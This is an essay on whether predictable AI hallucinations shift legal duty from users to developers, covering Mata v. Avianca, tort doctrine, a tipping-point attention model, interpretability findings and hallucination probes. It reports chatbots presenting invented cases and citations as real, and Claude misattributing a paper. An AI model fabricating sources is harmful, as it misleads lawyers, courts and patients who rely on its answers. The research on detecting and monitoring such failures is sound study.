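# Whether predictable AI failures shift legal duty from users to developers

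## How the law decides who answers for a harmful AI output

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, is the best-known example of lawyers relying on legal authorities that an AI model invented. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal case law through his firm's research subscription, so he asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for decisions that would counter this defense. It produced six that did not exist, with plausible names, citations and quotations. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited.

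In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. But court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file, and Rule 11 of the federal rules requires them to make a reasonable inquiry first. Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Castel did not believe his claim that he still thought this until May, because Avianca's lawyers had reported in March that they could not find the cases, the court had ordered copies in April, and Schwartz himself had searched for one of the decisions and could not find it. Castel found bad faith and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the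 court also dismissed Mata's claim against the airline.

Rule 11 lets a judge penalise only lawyers, law firms and parties. OpenAI, the company behind the tool, was not a party, so the court had no reason to consider whether it bore any responsibility.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output that presents invented facts or sources as real. It has since become a routine problem for courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on such material, listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. The vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

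In 2023 a lawyer could still claim to be surprised by AI fabrication. Researchers have now begun to explain some failures by what happens inside the model, and in a few cases to predict them. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately simplified model of one component to argue that fabrication is partly deterministic, and so a foreseeable engineering risk. They think the immediate consequence is for lawyers, who can no longer call fabrication unimaginable, and that vendor liability may become viable later. But the same premise could support the opposite conclusion, that developers should be responsible for preventing a failure if it follows from how their model works and they could calculate when it will happen.

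In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, pending in a federal court in Illinois, an insurer is suing the developer of ChatGPT. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out the insurer's allegations. A woman who had settled a disability claim allegedly dismissed her lawyers after consulting ChatGPT, then used it to write more than 60 filings, which included a fabricated citation, to try to reopen the matter. OpenAI argues that the insurer should direct its complaint at the individuals who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tool. The claims are for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence, so the case may well end without a ruling on negligence. OpenAI faces many other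 suits, including those that eight state attorneys general announced on a single day in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### From the developer to the injured person

A harmful AI output usually involves several parties. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to build and release it. The deployer, such as a hospital or software vendor, uses the model in its own service. The user relies on the output and may be a professional or a consumer. The injured person may be the user, the user's client or patient, or a stranger.

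The chain can be shorter. In *Mata*, OpenAI both developed ChatGPT and offered it to the public, so there was no separate deployer, and Schwartz was the user. Castel wrote that fake opinions can harm the opposing party, which wastes money exposing them, as well as the court, the client, and the judges whose names appear on them. In *Nippon Life*, the user was a consumer, and the party now complaining is an insurer on the other side of her dispute.

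An injured person can sue one or more parties in the chain, but the claim has to fit a legal theory. For harm that nobody intended, the two main theories are negligence and product liability.

### Negligence, and where foreseeability enters

Tort law is the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Negligence is a tort claim that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends it as the best foundation for claims against developers. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them; that the defendant breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have; that the breach caused the harm; and that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind for which courts give compensation.

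Developers already owe a general duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, even people with whom they have no contract, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). This duty covers injury to people and property. Duties for other losses are narrower, which is a problem for a party like Avianca, whose loss was a legal bill. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional harm where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

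A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Zipursky (2009) wrote that foreseeability has a "triple role" in negligence, and he thought it one of the murkier ideas in the subject.

Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence case. The first is duty, which the judge decides. Courts generally look for a foreseeable risk of injury to a foreseeable plaintiff before they recognise a duty (Steenson, 2018). The second is breach, where the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, given how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and what a precaution would have cost. The third is proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected with the wrongful conduct. This is normally a jury question too, and the tests for it vary from place to place, as CALI's open textbook *Negligence* shows.

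American courts disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty analysis. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law courts may choose to follow, removed it from that analysis in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. According to Steenson (2023), the aim was to have judges decide policy and juries decide foreseeability. The Institute also replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", under which the jury considers whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct wrongful.

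A Nebraska case shows the effect of this change. A stranger walked past a school's front office and assaulted a five-year-old in a restroom. The trial judge ruled for the school district because the assault was not foreseeable. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *A.W. v. Lancaster County School Dist. 0001* (Gerrard, 2010). Everyone agreed that the school owed its pupils a duty of care. What the staff knew, when they knew it, and whether a reasonable person would have inferred a danger were questions of fact, and a judge who treats them as questions of duty takes them away from the jury. Under this approach, judges can still rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases, for stated policy reasons, and can end a case when no reasonable person could find the harm foreseeable.

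If foreseeability is part of duty, a developer can ask a judge to dismiss the case before any jury hears it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has made this kind of argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, contending that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If foreseeability is part of breach instead, a plaintiff with some evidence of what the company knew is much more likely to reach a jury.

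Evidence that a model's internal workings predict a failure could matter at all three points, though probably most at breach. There it makes the harm look more likely and, if it also points to a repair, makes the precaution look less burdensome. At proximate cause, it would help a plaintiff show that the injury was what one would expect from releasing the model unrepaired. How specific the developer's foresight must be is disputed.

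### Defective products

Product liability makes the companies that make and sell a product answer for harm from its defects. Defects come in three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit that departs from the maker's own design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of how the maker designed the product.
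- A failure to warn is a defect that lies in missing or inadequate information about a risk.

The jury judges the company's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a product liability case. The difference is clearest for manufacturing defects, where the maker is liable however careful it was. It is smaller for design and warning defects, because many courts apply tests close to reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore think "strict", the usual word for liability without fault, is a poor description of product liability as a whole. They call it a mix of standards that varies from state to state.

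A failure that follows from a model's internal workings will rarely be a manufacturing defect, because all copies of a model are identical and share the fault. The legal dispute will be about design or warnings.

It is less clear that an AI model is a "product". When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, there was little American case law on software, and it was not usually considered a product unless it was part of a physical object. Courts have shown some willingness to depart from that view. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, which Restrepo and colleagues cite, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design survive a motion to dismiss. That ruling only allows the case to continue, and Restrepo and colleagues concede that there is no settled doctrine for failures in AI legal research.

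### When a hidden mechanism comes to light

Courts have dealt before with a failure whose mechanism nobody understood until it had hurt someone. The clearest example is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations under the same spinal anaesthetic at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralysed from the waist down.

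The anaesthetic came from its maker, Ciba, in sealed glass ampoules. The outside of the glass was not sterile and a needle might touch it, so the hospital's senior anaesthetist had begun storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. Dr Graham, who treated both men, did the same. He knew that phenol in the spine would be a disaster and inspected every ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see. Phenol had seeped in through such cracks, and he injected it along with the anaesthetic.

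The court held that Graham had not been negligent. Competent anaesthetists in 1947 were unaware of the risk, which a textbook first brought to the British profession's attention in 1951. A strong dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak. Some hospitals used one, but Graham had never heard of the precaution. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

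The second argument concerned the cracks themselves. Someone on the staff had presumably knocked the ampoules, and Denning was prepared to call that careless. He still held that the hospital was not liable for the paralysis, because the only foreseeable result of a knock was the loss of some anaesthetic. Somebody would check an ampoule for damage before using it. An American lawyer would recognise this as a ruling on proximate cause. Denning thought that duty, causation and remoteness (the English term for the outer limit of liability) overlapped, and that it would often be simpler to ask whether the consequence was within the risk.

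The discovery raised the duty of the people who used the ampoules but did not change the duty of Ciba, the maker. The two men had also sued Ciba, but their lawyers stopped arguing that the anaesthetic was bad on delivery, and the trial judge dismissed that part of the case. Lord Justice Somervell noted in his judgment that Ciba itself used the deep-dye method, but none of the three judges considered whether Ciba should have told the hospitals.

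*Roe* gives only limited support to a developer who might argue that professionals must change how they work once the mechanism of harm is known. The hospital's own practice had created the hazard in that case, and once the staff understood it, they could end it by giving up phenol or adding a dye. A fault inside an AI model is part of what the developer built, and a doctor or lawyer using the model cannot see it.

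Denning also mentioned a rule that bears more directly on AI, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it could reasonably expect someone to examine the product before it did any harm. *Mata* fits that rule rather well, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. In *Roe*, however, the examination took place and found nothing.

### A dosing error, and two questions

A hypothetical medical chatbot correctly states the maximum doses of two drugs with similar names, except under certain internal conditions, when it confuses them and gives one drug's limit for the other. The wrong answer looks the same as any other answer. Researchers at the developer have found the conditions and can tell from the model's internal state when the error will occur.

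The chatbot exists in two versions. In the version for doctors, a hospital deploys it, a doctor reads the answer and prescribes a drug, and a patient takes it. In the version for consumers, people ask about their own medicine and then take it. The harm in both versions is physical, so it clearly falls within the general duty of care, while a financial loss such as a wasted legal bill may not. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a California suit resembling the consumer version, in which a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

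Asking whether the researchers' finding "shifts" responsibility from the user to the developer combines two questions: whether the developer gains a duty, and whether the user loses one. The developer's duty could be to repair the fault, to block the answer when the conditions arise, or at least to warn. The developer can gain such a duty without the user losing one, because both can have legal duties at the same time.

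Even if a court decides that the developer should have repaired the dosing fault, the doctor may still have been careless not to check a surprising dose against a drug reference, and the court can hold both responsible. If the developer publishes the finding about the fault, it might add to both duties, because the developer now has to deal with the fault and a doctor who has read the notice has to check those two drugs every time. The doctor can also be blameless without the developer being at fault, for instance if the patient was harmed before anyone could have discovered the mechanism. The patient may then recover nothing, like the two men in Chesterfield. With the consumer version, there is less reason to ask whether the user was careless, since few people would expect someone at home to check a chatbot's answer against a pharmacology text.

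On the view that Gerrard adopted in Nebraska, the developer owed patients reasonable care all along, and the finding changes only what reasonable care requires. A judge who treats foreseeability as part of duty might instead hold that the developer had no duty about this particular error until somebody could have foreseen it. Gerrard thought the two approaches were much the same, except that under his, the jury normally decides.

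## What can be predicted about AI failures from inside the model

The dosing example assumed that researchers could tell, from the chatbot's internal state, when it was about to give the wrong limit. That is a strong assumption. Most of what people know about AI failures is vaguer, and it helps to separate four degrees of knowledge:

- People know that the failure happens.
- People know how often it happens, for a given model and a given kind of question.
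- Researchers have found the cause inside the model, and can produce or remove the failure by changing the part responsible.
- The developer can predict the failure in the system people actually use, before the output appears.

Only the last degree is full mechanistic predictability. Researchers may reach these degrees in a different order. A detector can pick up a signal that correlates with fabrication even when nobody knows the cause, and researchers can find the cause in one example without being able to predict which future answers it will affect.

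It has been clear since *Mata* that chatbots fabricate, but how often they do so is harder to determine. Charlotin's database gives no rate because it leaves out the AI-assisted filings that were sound. Researchers get rates from test collections such as RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. In the RAGTruth test set used in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), 943 of 2,700 answers, about 35%, contain at least one such passage. That figure does not apply to other products. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that even within RAGTruth, rates differ between models and between tasks.

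The way developers train language models also explains why the rate is above zero. They first train a model to continue text, which rewards a plausible guess whether or not the model has the relevant fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, run without its usual chat format. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Such a sentence usually ends with a sport, so a sport was a reasonable guess. Later training discourages these guesses but does not eliminate them. A developer can therefore expect fabrication, especially about obscure facts, but cannot tell from this explanation which answers will contain it.

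### The tipping-point model

Restrepo and colleagues go further and argue that a fabrication can occur at a calculable point. They build on a formula that two of them, the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, published a year earlier in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). Johnson and Huo derived it for a single attention head, a component that determines how much weight each earlier word gets when a language model picks the next one. Commercial models have many heads in each of many layers.

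A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Restrepo and colleagues let each token stand for a type of content in a legal brief. They give each type a vector, a list of numbers that one can draw as an arrow:

- A, undisputed facts: (0.4, −0.3)
- B, correct law: (0.8, 0)
- C, the hard legal question: (−0.2, −0.2)
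- D, fabricated law: (0.9, 0.5)

The calculation relies on the dot product of two vectors. To get it, one multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results. It is large when both arrows are long and point the same way. For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Take the dot product of the latest token with every token so far, including itself. These are the attention scores.
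2. Raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. These are the attention weights.
3. Average the vectors of all the tokens so far, using those weights. The result is the context vector, which Johnson and Huo compare to a compass needle.
4. Output whichever type of content has the largest dot product with the context vector, add it to the text, and start again.

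The example follows *Mata*. The lawyer's prompt has the form ACCA: a fact, two pieces of the hard question (whether the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit), and another fact. The model first outputs two A tokens, which in effect repeat the facts, and then six B tokens, which state correct law. The context vector is then about (0.590, −0.107). Its dot product is 0.472 with B and 0.477 with D, so the next token is D. In the imagined brief, that token corresponds to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz.

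The flip comes when the dot products with B and D are equal. Solving for the number of B tokens that come first gives the formula

n\* = [m × e^(A·B) × A·(B − D)] ÷ [e^(B·B) × B·(D − B)]

where m is the number of A tokens and one rounds the answer up to a whole number. (The full version also divides the exponents by a scaling constant, which works out at 1 in this example.) Everything on the right is settled once the developer has trained the model and the user has written the prompt. Johnson and Huo therefore call the tipping point "hard-wired" from the start of the response. If commercial chatbots worked like this, anyone with access to the vectors could predict a fabrication before it appeared.

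### Which tokens push towards fabrication

Restrepo and colleagues attribute the failure to the hard question, C. They call it "the primary destabilizing element" and say that it keeps pulling the context vector towards fabrication. They argue that the tool is therefore most likely to fail on unsettled law, where a lawyer most needs help.

Their own numbers show the opposite. To see which way a token pushes, take its dot product with D − B, which is (0.1, 0.5). A positive result favours fabrication over correct law, and a negative result favours correct law. Each push then counts in proportion to the token's attention weight. Just before the flip, the totals are as follows, with the weights left undivided for simplicity:

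| Type of token | How many | Push of each | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, facts | 4 | −0.11 | 1.38 | −0.61 |
| C, hard question | 2 | −0.12 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| B, correct law | 6 | +0.08 | 1.90 | +0.91 |

Together, the facts and the hard question hold fabrication back by 0.81. Each token of correct law pushes toward fabrication by about 0.15, so the model starts fabricating after the sixth. The hard question delays this change. With the same four fact tokens and no question tokens, the model would start fabricating after four tokens of correct law. If the two question tokens are just deleted from the original prompt, the model goes straight to correct law and fabricates after only two tokens of it.

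The formula also gives four for this example, but the step-by-step calculation gives six. The formula leaves C out on the assumption that C is perpendicular to the plane of the other three vectors, but in this example all four vectors lie in the same plane.

Johnson and Huo's other papers support the arithmetic, not the legal paper's text. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, published a month before the legal paper, Johnson and Huo (2026) use the same four vectors and state that this C delays the flip. A different C, (0.2, 0.2), points towards D and brings the flip forward. In a later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) explain that in this regime outputs of type B push the system towards D, while content resembling the prompt can push it back.

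Lawyers may still be right to worry more about hard questions, since fabrication is more common where the facts are obscure, but this model does not explain that pattern. It better supports another of the legal paper's warnings, that a run of correct output is no reason to be less careful.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of vectors. The model ends up fabricating because B's dot product with D (0.72) is larger than its dot product with itself (0.64). If the first number in D were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model would never flip. Restrepo and colleagues chose the vectors for illustration and did not measure them in a real system. They acknowledge this and the other simplifications, which are a single attention head and greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the top-scoring token. Chatbots often pick at random among likely tokens, which would make the timing of the flip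 less exact. The example shows that a deterministic flip can occur in a stripped-down version of one component, so it is only a possible cause of fabrication in ChatGPT.

### Testing the formula on real models

The 2025 paper gave one worked example and did not test the idea on a trained model. The 2026 papers test it by measuring B and D instead of choosing them. The researchers write six phrases that express the desirable answer to a question, such as "The Earth is round", and six that express the undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat". They run the phrases through a model and average its internal vectors at the second-to-last layer for each set. They feed in the question, let the model generate one token, and compare the resulting vector with the two averages. The formula predicts whether undesirable content will come immediately or only after some desirable content.

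In the first round, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are tiny by current standards, and one is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question. A rule that always predicts "immediately" would have been right in 13. Johnson and Huo then added a model with 12 billion parameters, and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports 19 correct out of 21. The paper calculates the statistical significance of this result against a coin toss, which is too easy a comparison given how well the "immediately" rule did on the smaller set.

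The formula gives some information about real models, but its predictions are coarse. It separates immediate failures from delayed ones but doesn't predict which sentence will be wrong. It also requires someone to write out the wrong answer in advance, which is easy for the shape of the Earth but much harder for a court decision the chatbot has not yet invented. Johnson and Huo suggest taking undesirable examples for a legal assistant from the records of sanctioned lawyers, and for a medical assistant from documented misdiagnoses, but their tests used questions such as "Are vaccines dangerous?"

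Negation also caused problems for this method. "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" have nearly the same words, and the model's internal vectors for them are close together. The vectors for two statements of a drug's maximum dose that differ only in the number would probably be close together too, so the dosing error would be a hard case for this method.

The evidence for commercial chatbots is indirect. Johnson and Huo cannot see the internal vectors of a model like ChatGPT-4o, so they rely on studies of outputs. In one study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the chatbot high-risk prompts and found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses. Johnson and Huo argue that the pattern of these failures fits their formula.

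They also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. As they had expected, the next message was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier content was undesirable, and the length of the conversation made no clear difference. The analysis used other researchers' labels for the messages, so it tests a consequence of the theory but provides little evidence about the mechanism.

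Huo and Johnson have since extended the theory to many layers. They concede that the one-head version involves "massive over-simplifications" and note that legal commentators have taken it up anyway. They also say the new theory does not cover every way a language model can fail. On the four degrees, this work offers a possible cause and a rough forecast in small models whose internals are public, but it does not yet predict fabrications in a system that lawyers or doctors use.

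### A circuit for "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have better evidence of a cause, from a commercial model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, using a second, more readable model that approximates it. The second model breaks the internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a concept a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming. The researchers traced how features activate or suppress one another, then checked this in the original model by turning features up or down and watching the output.

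When researchers asked Claude, in its normal chat format, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a sports figure. They traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers switch on and suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

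The interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named a sport apparently at random, which in one version was chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, the output sometimes expressed uncertainty. The finding also fits earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who identified features for known and unknown entities by another method.

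The same circuit seems to explain a fabrication that the researchers had not induced. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Claude could not supply a correct title. When the researchers turned down the "known answer" features far enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study.

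This meets a fairly demanding standard for knowing a cause, because changing the part changes the result. It is also close to what went wrong in *Mata*, where ChatGPT made up legal authorities. But there are reasons not to rely on this evidence too heavily. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the explanation. One intervention, turning up the "unknown name" features, was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The researchers also gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their examples from these successes and present them as proof that such mechanisms exist.

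Scale is the main obstacle to prediction. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A developer could not do that for every question a hospital sends, but it could use the finding to decide what to monitor. If "known answer" features are active while the features for an actual answer are not, that might be a useful warning sign, though a handful of case studies cannot show how often it would be right.

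### Detectors that run while the model writes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using answers already labelled as sound or fabricated, so that it can score new output. Using a probe takes less work than understanding the mechanism behind a failure, and it can run quickly. The internal state behind each token exists before the token becomes part of the answer, as *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) points out, so a system could intervene before then.

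In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to lawyers and doctors. They had open models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts, some about landmark court cases. Claude then searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labeled it as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on these labels to catch invented names, dates and citations by scoring each token as the model wrote it.

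A common measure for detectors is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fabrication higher than a randomly chosen sound item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe reached 0.90. A method that takes more computation, generating several answers and measuring how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. The probe did just as well on medical prompts unlike those in its training data.

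Even with an AUC of 0.90, the probe can give mostly false warnings when few items are fabricated. When Obeso and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 10% of genuine items, it caught about 70% of fabricated ones. In a legal memo with 100 names and citations, five of them invented, the probe at that setting would flag three or four of the invented ones and nine or ten real ones. About three in four warnings would be false, and one or two inventions would be missed.

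They also tried having the system decline to answer whenever a score got too high. Cutting fabrications by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method is not reliable enough for production use. In a test of their labelling process with deliberately planted errors, it found about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items.

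The probe looks for things that do not exist, so it can also miss the many errors in which everything mentioned is real and only the connection is wrong. Obeso and colleagues name this as the main limit of their approach. The chatbot in the dosing example makes this kind of error when it gives one drug's true limit for another drug. The same probes did fairly well at spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they may catch some of these errors. But a detector good enough for *Mata* might still not protect the patient.

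### Warnings before the first word

Obeso and colleagues flag a fabrication as it appears. A warning before the answer starts would be more useful, since the system could then refuse or look up the answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. They read each model's internal state after it had processed the question but before it began answering.

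Roy and colleagues found a weak signal. In the two clearest cases, the AUC at this point was 0.66 and 0.63, somewhat higher than four tokens into the answer. The difference in the first case had a p-value of 0.012, which is above the threshold of about 0.007 set by the usual correction for testing seven models, though they think the difference is statistically solid even after allowing for the number of models. They found no reliable signal at any point in models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

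Once the answer was complete, a much simpler measure, the probability that the model had assigned to its own words, was a better guide to errors than the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes easily beat such measures, but they tested mainly long text, where one improbable word may reflect style rather than error. They also had far more training data, about 25,000 labelled samples. On short trivia answers, one of their simple measures slightly outperformed their basic probe in the smaller of their two main models.

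Roy and colleagues then tried to repair the errors. They took the direction in the model's internal state that separated correct from incorrect answers, and pushed the state along it before the answer began. This did not correct a single wrong answer in any of the seven models, at any of the six strengths tested. The probe may therefore have found something that only accompanies the error, rather than its cause. But the test counted only correct answers as success, and a model that lacks a fact cannot supply it. An "I don't know" would have counted as a failure, though that is the response Lindsey and colleagues got when they turned down the "known answer" features. It may well be possible to stop a model from fabricating an answer even when it can't be made to give the correct one.

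Other 2026 results on early detection are mixed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used internal states to judge a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions and reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability of the words. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a detector on LLaDA, which fills in its answer over a series of steps instead of from left to right. The detector caught 66% to 88% of errors, depending on the set of questions, with a false-alarm rate of up to 30%. It typically caught them within the first quarter of the process. Most of its signals come from the model's behavior, such as whether repeated answers agree, so this is not really an interpretability result.

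### How late the alarm comes

Most studies report whether a detector can tell good text from bad, but they seldom report how much bad text gets out before the detector flags it. Itkin measured this delay on RAGTruth. His detectors used statistics of the text and the probabilities of the words, not internal activity, so his results don't directly show how probes would perform, but they do give an idea of how hard the task is.

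He allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens that were not hallucinated. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so even this setting means about one false alarm per answer. Every detector still missed more than two thirds of the points where a hallucination began. When the best detectors caught a hallucination, they took 11 to 13 tokens to react, and the average hallucinated passage was about 11 tokens long. The typical invented citation would therefore already be on the screen when the alarm came.

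Itkin calculates that an ideal detector using the same signals would need between one and two tokens, far fewer than these detectors need. Most of the gap arises because the detectors extract little of the available information, which he thinks would be hard to fix with the same signals. A system could hold back the whole answer until a check was complete. This would remove the delay, but the detectors would still miss errors.

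### Using a detector on another model

Developers replace their models often, so a detector that works on only one version is of limited use. Two findings seem to conflict on whether probes transfer between models. Obeso and colleagues report that they carry over well, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, but *Grounding Probes* states that a probe built for one model cannot be applied to another.

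A probe on model Y can check text that model X wrote, once that text is fed to Y. The same probe cannot be used on X itself, because the numbers that describe X's internal state are arranged differently, so a new model needs a new probe. This takes little work if the labelled examples already exist. *Grounding Probes* puts the time to extract the internal states at under an hour per model on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, plus a search for the best layer if the model is of an unfamiliar type.

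A hospital or software vendor could check a commercial chatbot's text by having an open model read it, without access to the chatbot's internals. But this is closer to having a second reader than to predicting a failure from its mechanism, because the text already exists and nobody has looked inside the model that made the mistake.

Detectors also need adjusting to each use, because the threshold for raising an alarm depends on how common fabrication is in that setting. A hospital could not simply adopt a threshold chosen on RAGTruth. Test scores can also mislead. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that one widely used test puts the correct and the fabricated answer in the same prompt, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

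Some developers may prefer to monitor a model's general tendencies instead of individual errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits such as flattery or a readiness to hallucinate. Researchers can derive a vector automatically from a written description of a trait. They can then use it to monitor the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or add it during further training so that the model does not acquire the trait from the data. A developer could use these methods to detect, and perhaps help prevent, an increased tendency to fabricate before a new version affects any user, but not to identify the false citation in a particular brief.

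To detect the dosing error, a developer would need a narrower tool than any of these. The developer would have to collect many labelled examples of the two drugs being confused, train a probe on them for the current model, and test it on real questions from doctors to measure how often it raises false alarms. This is a much smaller job than detecting fabrication in general, because the error concerns two known drugs. The developer could also check every answer about those drugs against a published dosing table, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism behind the error.

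## The case that duty stays with the informed user

On the view that duty stays with the user, it matters little that a lawyer cannot probe a chatbot's internal state, because the lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases and can look up every case in a draft. A doctor who knows that a chatbot may get a dose wrong can likewise check a drug reference. Both are licensed, know things about the client or patient that the developer does not, and charge for their judgment. Each new explanation of why the tool fails gives them less excuse for being surprised when it does. Denning's remark in *Roe* about hospitals that ignored the textbook's warning lends this argument some support.

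### The "black box" excuse

Restrepo and colleagues apply this argument to lawyers. In the early sanctions cases, lawyers repeatedly told judges that they had not known an AI tool could fabricate, or that they had mistaken it for a curated database like Westlaw. Restrepo and colleagues call this the "black box" defence and argue that surprise is no excuse when the engineering risk was foreseeable.

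They then work out what this means under the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which most states use as the template for their own rules on lawyers' conduct:

- Competence (Rule 1.1): lawyers must keep up with the risks of the technology they use. Restrepo and colleagues think this now includes knowing that a tool can invent an authority after a long run of sound text.
- Diligence (Rule 1.3): lawyers must check every citation, quotation and holding. Sampling the first few paragraphs is not enough.
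- Candour (Rule 3.3): lawyers must not knowingly make false statements to a court. Filing an invented case unawares is a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a failure of candour when the lawyer learns, or has strong reason to suspect, that the case is false and relies on it anyway, as happened in *Mata*.
- Supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3): partners must train and oversee the people who use these tools. In one Massachusetts case, a senior lawyer tried to blame interns for the invented citations.

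Professional bodies had reached much the same position without relying on arguments from physics. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA told lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. Authorities in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have given similar guidance. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas now requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page.

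Restrepo and colleagues concede that judges do not need the tipping-point theory to punish lawyers, because Rule 11 and the other existing duties are sufficient. They expect the theory to serve as evidence of foreseeability, including in malpractice suits by clients. A client who lost a claim because the lawyer filed invented authorities would have to prove breach, causation and damage, and the lawyer's failure to verify them would be evidence of breach. Restrepo and colleagues do not think every unchecked citation leads to a penalty. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), the judge declined to impose one because nobody had established bad faith.

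They leave claims against developers to the future and rest their main conclusion on the rules that already govern lawyers.

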